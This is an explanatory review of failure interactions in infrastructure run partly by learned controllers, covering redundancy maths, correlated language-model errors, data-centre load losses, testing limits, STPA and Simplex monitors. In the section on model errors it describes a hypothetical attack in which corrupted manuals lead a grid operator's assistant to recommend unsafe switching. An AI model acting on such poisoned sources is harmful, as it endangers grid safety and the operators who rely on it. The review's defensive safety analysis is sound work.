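The two models are compatible because their links represent different things. In the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, a link between networks represents dependence, so a node fails if it loses its partner. In the model by Brummitt and colleagues, a link is a route for sharing load. A power grid and its control network are more like the first model, and two neighbouring power grids are more like the second.

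Power engineers object that topological models leave out the physics of electricity. When a power line fails, its current shifts to parallel lines according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away rather than adjacent. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network, and compared the loss of connections after each failure with the size of the blackout in a model of power flow. The correlation was only 0.48, and many failures that cut few connections caused very large blackouts.

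An earlier network study argued that attacks on lightly used substations could do disproportionate damage. But in the power-flow model, losing the ten busiest nodes caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 5% for ten of the least busy. The shape of the network is also a problem, since Cotilla-Sanchez (2011), in *Comparing the Topological and Electrical Structure*, found that the three main North American grids differ substantially from random networks and other abstract designs.

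Adding the physics can reverse the conclusion about interdependence. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) linked a model of the Polish power grid to a communication network that carried measurements and commands. When a line was overloaded, a control centre could adjust supply and demand before the line failed. The researchers removed 5% of the grid's nodes at random and varied how many nodes had a communication link.

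| If the local power fails | Effect of more links on the grid |
|---|---|
| Batteries keep communications running | More robust |
| Communication nodes fail in proportion to the local power cut | More robust |
| Communication nodes fail in the same way, and generators and customers shut down when their link is lost | Less robust |

Korkali and colleagues call the last design unrealistic because industry standards try to prevent it. The model by Buldyrev and colleagues leaves out the benefit of communication, so adding links can only do harm. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay agree that the physics is essential, but in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (2014) they still found that the dependencies could cause cascades. Their control method limits the damage by redistributing power so that no line overloads and every communication node still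 connected to the grid has enough electricity.

When equipment relies on a learned controller, the effect of losing contact with the model depends largely on how the equipment responds. A pump that switches to a safe local setting loses only the model's benefits, but if the pump stops instead, the communication fault can cause a water shortage.

### When two safeguards share a cause

Engineers often install two channels for one safety job, such as two sensors that can each shut down a reactor. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that a shared cause can make both channels fail, and that the nuclear industry led the development of methods for estimating this risk.

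Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. A simple method called the beta-factor model splits the failures into two groups. If *q* is the chance that one channel fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is approximately

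*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

With *q* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.05, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million. Joint failure is about 50 times as likely as it would be if the channels were independent, and almost all of that probability comes from the shared cause. The table shows how much each improvement would help.

| Arrangement | Times all channels fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 1 |
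| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| The same, with each channel twice as reliable | 25 |
| The same as the second row, with a third channel that has the same shared cause | 50 |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 11 |

Making redundant channels less alike helps a great deal, but adding a third identical channel achieves almost nothing because it shares the weaknesses of the first two. Ariane 5's two guidance units, for example, were identical and had the same weakness.

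The same arithmetic applies to two neighbouring electricity companies that rely on each other for help in a shortage. Suppose each company's demand forecast is far too low on one day in 1,000. If these days are independent, both companies run short on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If the companies buy their forecasts from one vendor and 5% of the bad days have a shared cause, both run short on the same day about once in 54 years.

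The true share could be much higher. A record heat wave or a faulty software update could cause errors in both copies of the model at once. But neighbouring companies also have similar weather, so their bad days would partly coincide even if they used different vendors. The effect of sharing a model therefore depends on how much it adds to that overlap. A shared model may also be more accurate than anything a small company could build, and if it makes bad days rare enough, it could reduce joint shortages despite the overlap.

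Conventional products carry the same risk, as the identical inverter settings in the Blue Cut Fire showed. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the calculation for software in digital control systems, partly because operators have too little data on joint software failures to estimate *β* directly. They have even less data for learned components, which have been in use for a shorter time.

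Engineers can model some shared causes explicitly instead of treating them all as an unknown percentage. Guidance from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, uses the common-cause category for significant dependencies that the main plant model does not represent explicitly. Two companies that know they use the same vendor can include that vendor in the model as a possible cause of failure and use *β* only for shared causes they have not identified.

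### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying from different vendors reduces the risk only if their models fail on different occasions. Studies of language models suggest that failures often overlap more than the variety of models would imply. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models that had answered the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

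Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. An operator that buys the two best products may therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expected.

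Models sold under different companies' names may still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead even very different models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. They also measured how differently 38 models wrote, using how well a file-compression program could shrink pairs of their responses together. Models that wrote more differently shared fewer errors on all ten sets of test questions, though the association was modest. When groups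 of five models voted, groups chosen for variety on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Operators can therefore gain some independence by testing for it, but this result does not suggest they can get close to the ideal of one in a million.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate how much the models' flaws have in common, because unpredictable events also produce shared errors. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by 70 points in the same direction. But an electricity company still has reason to hold more power in reserve when an unavoidable surprise can throw off every forecast at once.

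None of these studies tested demand forecasts or fault detectors. Two companies may train their models on different meters, which would make the models' errors less alike, or use the same weather forecast, which would make the errors more alike. The companies could check how alike the errors are by comparing the dates of the worst ones, without access to each other's models.

Language models are also entering infrastructure companies as assistants, and the studies apply more directly to this use. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose vendor-supplied assistant looks up manuals and incident records. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that a hurried employee accepts. If several grid operators relied on the same source, the attacker could mislead them all. The review synthesizes other research, so it shows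 how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is.

### AI and electricity depend on each other

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, while the data centres that run it need power, water and telecommunications. Kolt and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls the water supply that cools data centres. If the controller ran in one of those data centres, a fault could cut off the cooling, shut down the controller and make the water supply harder to restore.

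That loop is hypothetical, but data centres have already disturbed the grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) describes one such case, on 10 July 2024, in an area of Virginia with many data centres. At about 7 p.m., a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, since many faults disappear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds. The equipment correctly cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, but each time the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

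Data centres have batteries that take over when the grid voltage drops. Many data centres return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Some also count the drops, and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. In one incident, the first three drops came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts.

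With so much less demand, the grid's frequency rose slightly and the voltage reached 7% above normal. Neither rise endangered the grid, though operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the attempts to reconnect the line and the data centres' counting rule. Each made sense alone, but the reconnection attempts produced the pattern that the data centres were set to treat as serious trouble.

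This was an interaction failure involving computing loads, and NERC does not attribute any part of it to a learned controller. The counting rule was fixed in advance and would have worked the same way whatever the computers were processing. NERC (2026) has since reviewed similar drops in demand at cryptocurrency mines. AI is relevant mainly because it adds to the demand for data centres, so more load can disappear at once.

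These losses of demand have grown. According to PJM, which runs the grid in a region that includes Virginia, data centres there again took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disabled another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid. Demand across PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. Operators brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

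The July 2026 event combined both routes. It began as a common-cause event, in which many data centres disconnected because they reacted in the same way to one fault. Their disconnection changed the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect in a cascade.

Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied designs from one site to the next, so the sites disconnected together. Savalia wants companies to abandon the counting rules and coordinate their settings with the grid's. He admits that some existing equipment cannot stay connected through such faults.

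The batteries protected the data centres as intended. Korkali and colleagues recommend backup power for this purpose, to stop a power failure from spreading to systems that depend on electricity. But when hundreds of data centres switch to backup power in the same second, they can disturb the grid.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances to follow in 2027. Similar rules for Texas's own grid took effect on 1 August 2026.

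## Can such failures be found before the system goes into service?

Engineers often judge whether equipment is safe by running it and counting its failures. This works well for common failures, but a dangerous interaction in a power grid or waterworks may be so rare that no practical test would include one. So engineers also look for such failures directly, by trying combinations of settings, analysing the design, proving properties of the software or simulating the plant.

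### What a long run without failures shows

If a controller has a small chance *r* of failing in any hour, its chance of running for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. To show that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

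In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined how long it would take to test conventional software for very rare failures. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified.

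Many infrastructure operators have easier targets. If 100 identical water plants run for three years without a dangerous failure, their combined 300 years of operation rule out a rate above about one such failure per plant per century. But this holds only if later conditions resemble those of the test, so it does not cover a heat wave hotter than any in those three years.

Testing is also easier when a system makes decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli assumed a flight computer that takes ten new inputs a second. If a program instead takes one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A daily demand forecast takes inputs at this rate, but testing it also requires realistic inputs, and ten years of records contain only about 3,650 days. A model that made no dangerous errors on those days could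 still make one about every 1,200 days.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, contrasts the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of some critical subsystems. The committee considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two figures measure different things, since one mislabelled image rarely causes an accident, but the contrast shows why the committee wants engineers to design the rest of the system to tolerate a learned component's mistakes.

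### Why retraining restarts the count

A record of failure-free hours applies only to the version that engineers tested. When programmers repair one routine in conventional software, they can at least argue that the other routines still behave as before, but retraining a model can change its response to every input. If a water company retrains its pump controller every month, each version runs for about 730 hours, and a month without failures rules out only failure rates above one every ten days. The company may reasonably believe that successive versions are alike, but the test hours do not establish this.

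Software engineers have tried to use evidence from earlier versions of a program to judge later ones by fitting a trend to the failures that remain after each repair. Butler and Finelli applied this to a program in which successive repairs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability required for a life-critical system, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. There is even less reason to expect a steady trend with retraining, because a new model can get cases wrong that the old one got right.

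Running several programs and taking a majority vote does not avoid the problem either. Suppose three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If shared mistakes instead make two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and made joint errors much more often than independence would predict.

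### Testing settings in pairs

A tester can create rare combinations of conditions on purpose. A system with 20 on-off settings has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, full combinations, which may be too many to try. But it has only 190 pairs of settings, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 760. A single test covers 190 of these, one for each pair.

Eight tests are enough to cover all 760. The first test has every setting off, which covers every pair with both settings off. Each setting is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, and no two settings are on in the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, which is enough for 20 settings. Any two settings are both on in at least one test, because two groups of four tests chosen from seven must overlap. Each is also on in at least one test where the other is off, because the two groups are the same size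 but not identical.

This method, called combinatorial testing, is efficient if failures depend on only a few settings. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that in 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions at once. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six settings but warns that this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

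The recall figures may be too favourable, because only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail to analyse, and simple faults may be easier to describe. Results also vary between systems. Studies have found that pair tests could identify from 50% to 97% of faults (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009). In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pair tests found over 80% of some kinds of planning flaw but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interfaces.

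A tester also has to choose the right values. Kuhn and colleagues count the Ariane 5 explosion as a failure with a single trigger, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. Even the simplest test plan would have exposed it if the values tested had included Ariane 5's velocity. The review adds that the method may be less effective where failures depend on the order of events. The two voltage controllers that enlarge each other's corrections are such a case, since their deviation grows over several steps.

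Learned components make testing harder still. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers must first reduce a continuous quantity, such as temperature, to a limited number of values. They usually assume that the system behaves the same way throughout the range each value represents. That assumption is reasonable for a written rule with known thresholds but risky for a neural network. The National Academies committee gives the example of an image classifier that recognised a school bus, then labelled it an ostrich after changes too small for people to see.

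Researchers have tried measuring test coverage inside a neural network by checking how many of its artificial neurons a set of tests activates. *M³-Test* (2026) cites evidence that activating more neurons does not reliably reveal more defects. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing relies on the assumption that most failures involve few factors. The evidence for that assumption comes mainly from conventional software, and failures in a model that combines hundreds of inputs might not follow the same pattern.

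### A hazard analysis of a learned pump controller

While combinatorial testing starts from a list of settings, STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, starts from the harm people want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides STPA into four steps, which we can apply to a hypothetical waterworks.

The waterworks pumps treated water to a tank on a hill, and it flows down from there to a town. A learned controller decides when to run the pump, using a level sensor in the tank, a demand forecast and the price of electricity. Its training rewarded low pumping costs.

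**The first step is to define the losses and hazards.** The company wants to avoid illness, loss of water for homes and fire crews, and damage to equipment. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is water pressure in the town's pipes falling below its minimum, which could let dirty groundwater leak in. Analysts do not yet name causes, such as a broken sensor, because naming some this early would make others easier to overlook.

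In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. An operator supervises the learned controller, which commands the pump. Above them are the engineers who retrain the learned controller and the manager who sets its cost target. For each controller, the analysts ask what information it needs and where that information comes from. In this plant, they find that the learned controller receives no signal showing whether water is flowing through the pump.

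**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, depending on the situation.

| Problem with the command | Example for "run the pump" |
|---|---|
| Missing | The controller leaves the pump off when the tank is nearly empty |
| Harmful in this situation | The controller runs the pump while its inlet valve is closed |
| Wrong time or order | The controller waits for cheap electricity and starts too late to refill the tank before the morning peak |
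| Wrong duration | The controller stops the pump before the tank holds enough water to fight a fire |

**Step 4: explain how each could happen.** These explanations are called loss scenarios. Three of them could leave the town without water:

- On a freezing night, ice holds the level sensor's float in place, so the reading stays at 80%. The controller's process model contains a nearly full tank, and it leaves the pump off while the real tank drains.
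- A new factory has raised the morning peak. The controller trained on older data, so it expects less demand and waits for the price to fall.
- The controller orders the pump to start, but a separate program that limits the site's power use blocks the order. Without a flow reading, the controller continues as if the tank were filling.

The first scenario has the same structure as the loss of Mars Polar Lander, which Thomas traces from a false signal to an incorrect state in the software to an unsafe command. In the third scenario, every part meets its specification. That scenario is also an example of the feature interaction problem, since both programs control the same pump.

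Each scenario suggests a repair. The company could add a fixed rule that starts the pump whenever the level drops below a certain point, regardless of the forecast, install a second sensor of a different type, connect a flow meter to the controller, and give the pump priority over the power limit. Engineers can also use the scenarios as test cases, for example by holding the level reading at 80% in a simulator to see what the controller does.

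STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how likely each scenario is. The *Handbook* acknowledges that the control diagram usually leaves out physical proximity, so analysts might miss a burst pipe that floods both the pump and its backup. Analysts can record that a learned controller might underestimate demand, but they have to test it to find out which inputs would make it do so, because they cannot read this from the model.

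The results also depend on the analysts' skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for STPA's last step, to help beginners who get stuck there and to reveal gaps in their scenarios.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Engineers had methods for finding hazards before STAMP. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways each part might fail and traces the consequences up to the whole system. The *Handbook* says that tools based on STAMP can find everything the older methods find, as well as other problems, such as accidents in which nothing breaks.

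*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA using 21 students, split at random into three groups of seven. The students analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy the students found them to use or understand. The experiment supports STPA, but a longer list of requirements does not necessarily make a system safer, and experienced engineers might have done better with the older methods.

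*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared analyses of a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision, and found that the two methods gave similar results. Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis for control systems in nuclear plants, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that traditional methods had ignored.

Other methods can also find problems that STPA misses. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, reports that the computer scientist Daniel Jackson reanalysed an example from Leveson's own book with Alloy, a software tool for checking designs, and found some things that STPA had missed. STPA is a useful addition, but operators have no good reason to drop the older methods, especially FMEA, which focuses on the broken parts that still cause many accidents.

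Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published safety argument for an advanced AI system. The analysis produced a list of unsafe control actions and identified causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside existing checks, such as tests of what a model can do. The study examined only one scenario on paper, so it shows that engineers can apply STPA to AI but not that doing so prevents accidents.

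### Contracts between parts

STPA relies on people to imagine how components might affect one another. Contract-based verification is meant to make part of this work mechanical. A contract lists what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For each assumption, engineers then check that another component's guarantee or a known fact about the plant supports it. Such a check could have caught the overflow in Ariane 5's guidance software.

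At the invented waterworks, suppose the tank begins each hour with 60 cubic metres more than the forecast requires. The pump delivers 120 cubic metres an hour, so a start five minutes late costs 10 cubic metres. The controller can then guarantee that the tank will not run out during the hour, provided that two assumptions hold:

- The pump starts no more than five minutes late.
- Demand exceeds the forecast by no more than 50 cubic metres.

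The worst case uses 10 + 50 = 60 cubic metres, which is exactly the reserve. If engineers later plan to replace the pump with one that may start ten minutes late, the worst case rises to 70 cubic metres, and the check fails before anyone installs the new pump. No part is defective, so testing the new pump alone would not have revealed the problem.

The pump's manufacturer can support the assumption about the pump with measurements and a guarantee, but the forecast's supplier can only report how accurate the forecast has been, for example that its error stayed within 50 cubic metres in 99.9% of past hours. At that rate, the contract gives no assurance for about nine of the 8,760 hours in a year. Those nine may all fall in one heat wave, when the town most needs the water, and the percentage may be wrong once demand changes.

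Perception is even harder to put into a contract. The National Academies committee observes that engineers do not know how to specify formally that an image contains a car. Training examples serve as the specification instead, but they can never include every possible input. A model can also match its examples for the wrong reason. One system learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

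The committee recommends dividing the conditions of use into scenarios, checking performance in each, and having a separate team collect the test data. For a waterworks, the scenarios might include frost, heat waves, burst mains and public holidays. Checking each one separately would prevent a good average from hiding poor results in a heat wave, but it cannot ensure that the list of scenarios is complete. Tests of whether a model can recognise unfamiliar situations are reliable only if the examples engineers choose resemble those the model will encounter later, and nobody can check this before the system is in use.

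The committee also criticises much machine learning research for evaluating only the model, usually by its accuracy. This supports one part of the claim, that ordinary testing tends to miss interactions between components. However, evaluating only the model is a current habit that companies can change.

In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few interacting components have to appear in one model and their failures interact in simple ways. Designers therefore have to plan for verification from the start, rather than expect to add it to a finished system whose parts all affect one another.

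### What a proof leaves open

Once engineers have written a contract, a mathematical proof can show that a program fulfils it for every input that meets the contract's assumptions, which no number of tests can do. Experts used to need years to write such a proof for a large program. In 2026, AI systems became able to write many of these proofs in a form that another program can check step by step.

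Proofs that take less work could help with retraining in particular, because a computer might repeat a proof overnight, while a count of failure-free hours starts again with each new version. But many learned components are too large for such proofs. In the National Academies report, the committee judges that methods for verifying neural networks are "orders of magnitude behind" the networks used for perception. Precise methods require too much computation even for medium-sized networks. A pump controller with a dozen inputs is much smaller, and designers can also limit a model's structure so that a proof applies to it, as Cui and colleagues did with their voltage controllers.

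Even a complete proof depends on its assumptions about the plant. Suppose an AI system proves that the pump controller never lets the tank run empty, as long as the level reading is within 10 centimetres of the true level. The proof would still be correct on the night ice held the float in place, but the tank would run empty because the assumption was false. Likewise, engineers could have proved that Ariane 5's guidance unit met its specification and still lost the rocket.

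A proof is still useful because its authors have to list their assumptions. The waterworks can then decide who checks the sensor in winter, and review the list whenever someone changes the pump. But the list covers only what is in the model. If the model omits a separate program that can block the pump, the proof will not show that this program could leave the town without water.

### Searching a simulator

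A simulator lets engineers test the parts together, including in conditions too dangerous to create on the real plant. Random tests are slow at finding rare failures. If one simulated week in 100,000 leaves the tank empty, engineers need to simulate about 300,000 random weeks for a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure. If each week takes a minute to simulate, this takes about seven months.

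A search program can use near misses to look for failures. It might score each simulated week by the lowest level in the tank, pick the week with the worst score and change it slightly, perhaps by moving a heat wave a day earlier. If the level drops further, the program keeps the change and tries another. The tests of IEE's partial self-driving system used this kind of search.

The method works best when the score worsens gradually as the system approaches failure. Ariane 5 flew normally until its guidance units shut down, so a search that scored only the rocket's deviation from its path would have had no near misses to follow. A search that tracked how close each number in the software came to its limit would have had a clear trend. Search also doesn't estimate how often a failure would occur.

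Simulated parts can behave better than real ones, so in hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the actual controller to a simulated plant, which sends it artificial sensor signals and responds to its commands. This can expose slow processors, delayed messages and numbers in the wrong format. Engineers never tested Ariane 5's guidance units this way with the rocket's real flight path.

The simulated plant may still be inaccurate. The learned heating controller at the German research factory, for example, achieved savings in simulation but not in real operation. The National Academies report also describes a learned controller that beat a champion in a drone race, but human champions easily outflew it after organisers changed the track slightly.

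Engineers often train a learned controller in the same simulator they use to test it. If a simulated tank refills faster than the real one, the controller will learn to start the pump too late, and the test will wrongly show that this is safe. False alarms are easier to deal with because engineers can check a reported failure against the real plant. Testing in a second simulator built by another team would expose some of the first simulator's errors, but not those that both teams copied from the same outdated pipe plan.

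## Can the design contain a failure that nobody foresaw?

Testing and analysis work best on failures that somebody can imagine or a search program can find. To limit the harm from other failures, engineers can design a plant to respond to a danger regardless of its cause. For example, a valve can close whenever the water in a tank gets too high, whether the cause is a bad forecast, a retrained model or two programs that interfere with each other. But this protection also depends on assumptions, and it adds parts that can fail.

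### The Simplex design

Simplex, a well-known design of this kind, follows a principle published in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The other is much faster, but nobody can prove that it works. The computer runs the fast program first and lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the list is in order, which takes a single pass. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct and usually quick, however many faults the fast program contains.

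In a physical plant, engineers often can't check whether a command is correct, but they can check whether it would leave the plant in a state from which it can recover. Simplex therefore has three parts:

- A high-performance controller runs the plant in normal conditions. It can be a learned component that nobody has verified.
- A fallback controller is simpler and perhaps less efficient, but engineers have verified that it keeps the plant safe.
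- A monitor hands control to the fallback controller before the plant leaves the region from which the fallback can recover it.

That region ends well before the point of disaster. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 paper, Foo points out that nobody can prevent a collision by braking just before the car hits the wall.

The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers that follow this principle. The normal one is sophisticated, and the secondary one uses control rules from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one could keep it stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this kind of design as separating capability from authority. A learned controller may be far more capable than its fallback, but it can act only while the monitor allows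 it.

According to Sha, the protection holds only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, the simple software runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for.

### A tank with a second pump

Suppose a learned controller runs a pump that fills a tank, raising the water level by 2 cm a second. If the controller fails to stop the pump, a monitor closes the inlet valve. Detecting the problem and closing the valve takes 15 seconds, during which the water may rise another 2 × 15 = 30 cm. The monitor must therefore act when the water is at least 30 cm below the overflow level. If it waits until the water is 10 cm below that level, the tank will overflow even though the monitor and valve both work.

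Later, the company connects a second pump to the same inlet, and a separate program starts it when electricity is cheap. Nobody tells the engineer who designed the monitor, which still acts at 30 cm.

| Pumps running | Rise per second | Time to reach the top from 30 cm below | Overflow before the valve closes, as depth in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original pump | 2 cm | 15 seconds | None |
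| The original and a pump half its size | 3 cm | 10 seconds | 15 cm |
| The original and an identical pump | 4 cm | 7.5 seconds | 30 cm |

If the second pump has its own pipe into the tank, closing the valve will not stop the overflow. Either way, the safeguard meant to contain interaction failures has failed because of one.

The monitor could instead divide the remaining height by the measured rate of rise and act when less than 15 seconds are left. With the smaller second pump already running, it would act when the water is 45 cm from the top. But if that pump starts when the water is 32 cm from the top, the remaining time drops immediately from 16 seconds to less than 11. To be safe, the designer has to assume the largest possible inflow and always leave 45 cm free, so the company loses 15 cm of storage.

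Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) note that Simplex relies on a model of the plant, so a physical change can make the calculated safe region wrong. To address this weakness, their design, *RSimplex*, adds a second monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model and switches to the fallback if the difference is too large. In the tank, an unexplained extra rise of 1 cm a second could trigger the switch long before the water was high. The method assumes that the sensors and actuators work and that engineers know an upper limit on the change, so it can handle an unannounced pump only if the pump's effect stays within that limit.

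### A neural network behind a monitor

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on real equipment. A small neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds. The index was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which a simple conventional controller could recover it. The monitor switched to the simple controller when the index reached 1, and returned control to the network only after the index had fallen below 0.1, to avoid rapid switching back and forth.

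When the pendulum received a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control. The network and the safety software ran in isolated sections of the same chip, so a crash or attack in one section should not corrupt the other. The control cycle lasted 4 milliseconds, and the network's answers took from 0.3 to almost 4 milliseconds to arrive. Calculating the index took less than a thousandth of a millisecond, and the monitor also checked whether the network had missed a deadline.

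In principle, one bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region in a single step, so the monitor should predict the result of each command before allowing it. Nesti and colleagues left this out because time was short, they had calculated the region cautiously, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also varied the pendulum's physical properties by 5% in simulation and found no state that the monitor wrongly classed as recoverable. But the pendulum's state can be described with four numbers, and such a search would be much harder on a water network with hundreds of pipes.

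### Shutdown systems and limits on authority

An independent safety shutdown system has its own sensor, logic and valve, and stops the process when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It can stop the harm from controllers that amplify each other's corrections, or from a forecast that no longer suits the program using it, but only if the danger affects what the sensor measures. A level switch, for example, cannot detect that the water in a tank is contaminated. The system also costs money to install and test, and each false alarm interrupts the service.

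At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) installed several coordinated controllers based on reinforcement learning to remove acid gases. The company trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. These results come from the vendor, which is still evaluating the project and does not report how often the safety functions had to intervene. The project does show that several learned controllers can run a process together without replacing the older protection.

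Engineers can also limit which commands a learned controller may give. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a university's cooling plant and a large commercial building. Every five minutes, the learned controller sent recommended settings to the building's ordinary control system, which could alter an unsafe recommendation or return to its own rules. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the conventional one at one site and 13% less at the other. The engineers retrained it daily, so no version had a long test record, but the building's checks did not depend on which version was running. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that these were two live experiments and not a lasting rollout.

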